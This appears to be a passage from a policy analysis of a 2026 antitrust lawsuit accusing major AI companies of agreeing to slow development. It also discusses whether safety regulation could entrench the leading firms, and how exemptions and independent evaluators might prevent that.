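The plaintiffs say they are paying the same price for models that will improve more slowly. If a $20 subscription were worth only $18 as a result, they would count the $2 difference as an overcharge, and the law would let them recover three times that amount. They admit that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected any product.

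They may also struggle to prove that an agreement to slow down exists. Musk's three words didn't commit his company to anything. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, but that doesn't limit how fast OpenAI may go. The private meetings could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed there.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit object when competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety.

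In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law. The court scheduled an initial case conference for 23 December.

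#### Safety work and agreed slowness

Lawyers distinguish joint safety work from an agreement to slow down. According to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing and sharing threat information lawful, because courts would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, the former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, agree that companies need no exemption for safety work. But Vinson & Elkins thinks the same defence would be fragile for a pact to slow innovation, which is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

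This helps explain a disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both could be right, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, and Amodei also wanted to limit the rate of progress.

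The law leaves companies free to slow down separately, but that is what they are least willing to do. Lawfare points out that no lab paused after the 2023 letter, because none could be confident the others would follow. Sacks said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", but such an agreement would be roughly what the plaintiffs accuse them of.

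Legislation avoids this problem because a law passed by Congress is not a private agreement, and American companies may generally lobby together for such a law. The voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with the main AI companies, including those in the lawsuit, does not give them this protection. A law would still need careful drafting to avoid regulatory capture.

### Hostile to technology, or greedy for it

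The same person can hardly hate technology and scheme to dominate its sale, so a critic who makes both accusations needs to direct them at different people. Yandle's pattern offers a way to do this, with the campaigners as the Baptists and the companies as the bootleggers.

The pattern fits only if both groups support the same rule, and on the largest questions they don't. The campaigners want a pause or a ban, which Amodei calls undesirable, and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's pacing is far too weak. EconoTimes suggests that an industry-led slowdown could help the industry put off strict legislation such as the Sanders bill. Companies with that aim would be working against the law the campaigners want. The pattern fits better where the two sides overlap, for instance on compulsory testing.

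Sincere fear and commercial interest may also exist within a single company. A safety researcher at Anthropic can sign a letter calling for a slowdown because she is frightened, while a colleague in sales notices that a slowdown would help the company keep its customers. The company could then support the letter without anyone lying about their motives.

But critics who adopt this explanation have to accept that the Baptists are sincere. Yandle's Baptists objected to Sunday alcohol sales, not to shopkeepers in general. The pattern can therefore explain why profit-seeking companies and worried campaigners might support the same rule, but it is no reason to think the campaigners are hostile to technology.

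A rule that benefits the leading companies is not necessarily bad. A restaurant with a clean kitchen profits when inspectors close the dirty one next door, and diners are still safer. But if a delay weakens competition, customers may pay more for worse products while it lasts. Anyone weighing a delay should count that loss, which could outweigh a small safety benefit.

### Signs that a proposal isn't protective

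A proposal is least likely to protect the leading companies if it sets a limit that their competitors can approach freely. The two strictest proposals do not. The pause in the Sanders bill would probably stop both the leader and a company six months behind it. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares the bill to India's old licensing system, in which big businesses hired lawyers and turned licences into an advantage over small ones. The treaty for a worldwide halt could preserve today's ranking of companies for decades, because people would go on using existing models. Its drafters work for a non-profit with no models to sell, so a proposal can protect the leading companies even if nobody designed it to do so.

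Exemptions should cover small developers and be hard to remove. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. In thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz discusses the objection that the regulator could move these thresholds. Congress could reserve that power for itself, but if the thresholds never fell, they would eventually miss dangerous models as methods improved. A reasonable compromise might let the regulator lower a threshold only after publishing evidence of danger and hearing from the companies that the change would affect.

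The people who check compliance should be independent of the companies they check. Huang and Isaac reported that critics asked whether Anthropic was too close to METR and Redwood Research, which Amodei had mentioned as possible evaluators. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the evaluators "can't be anyone they know". Hugging Face has asked to join Anthropic's programme, and admitting it would be a good sign because the company promotes open models. But evaluators from a competitor would need strict limits on what information they could take away, or inspection would become a way to copy the leader.

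Leading companies could also pay for smaller developers' tests and publish the safety methods they discover during a delay. Both steps would reduce the advantage the rules give them, and publishing the methods would also make their rivals' models safer.
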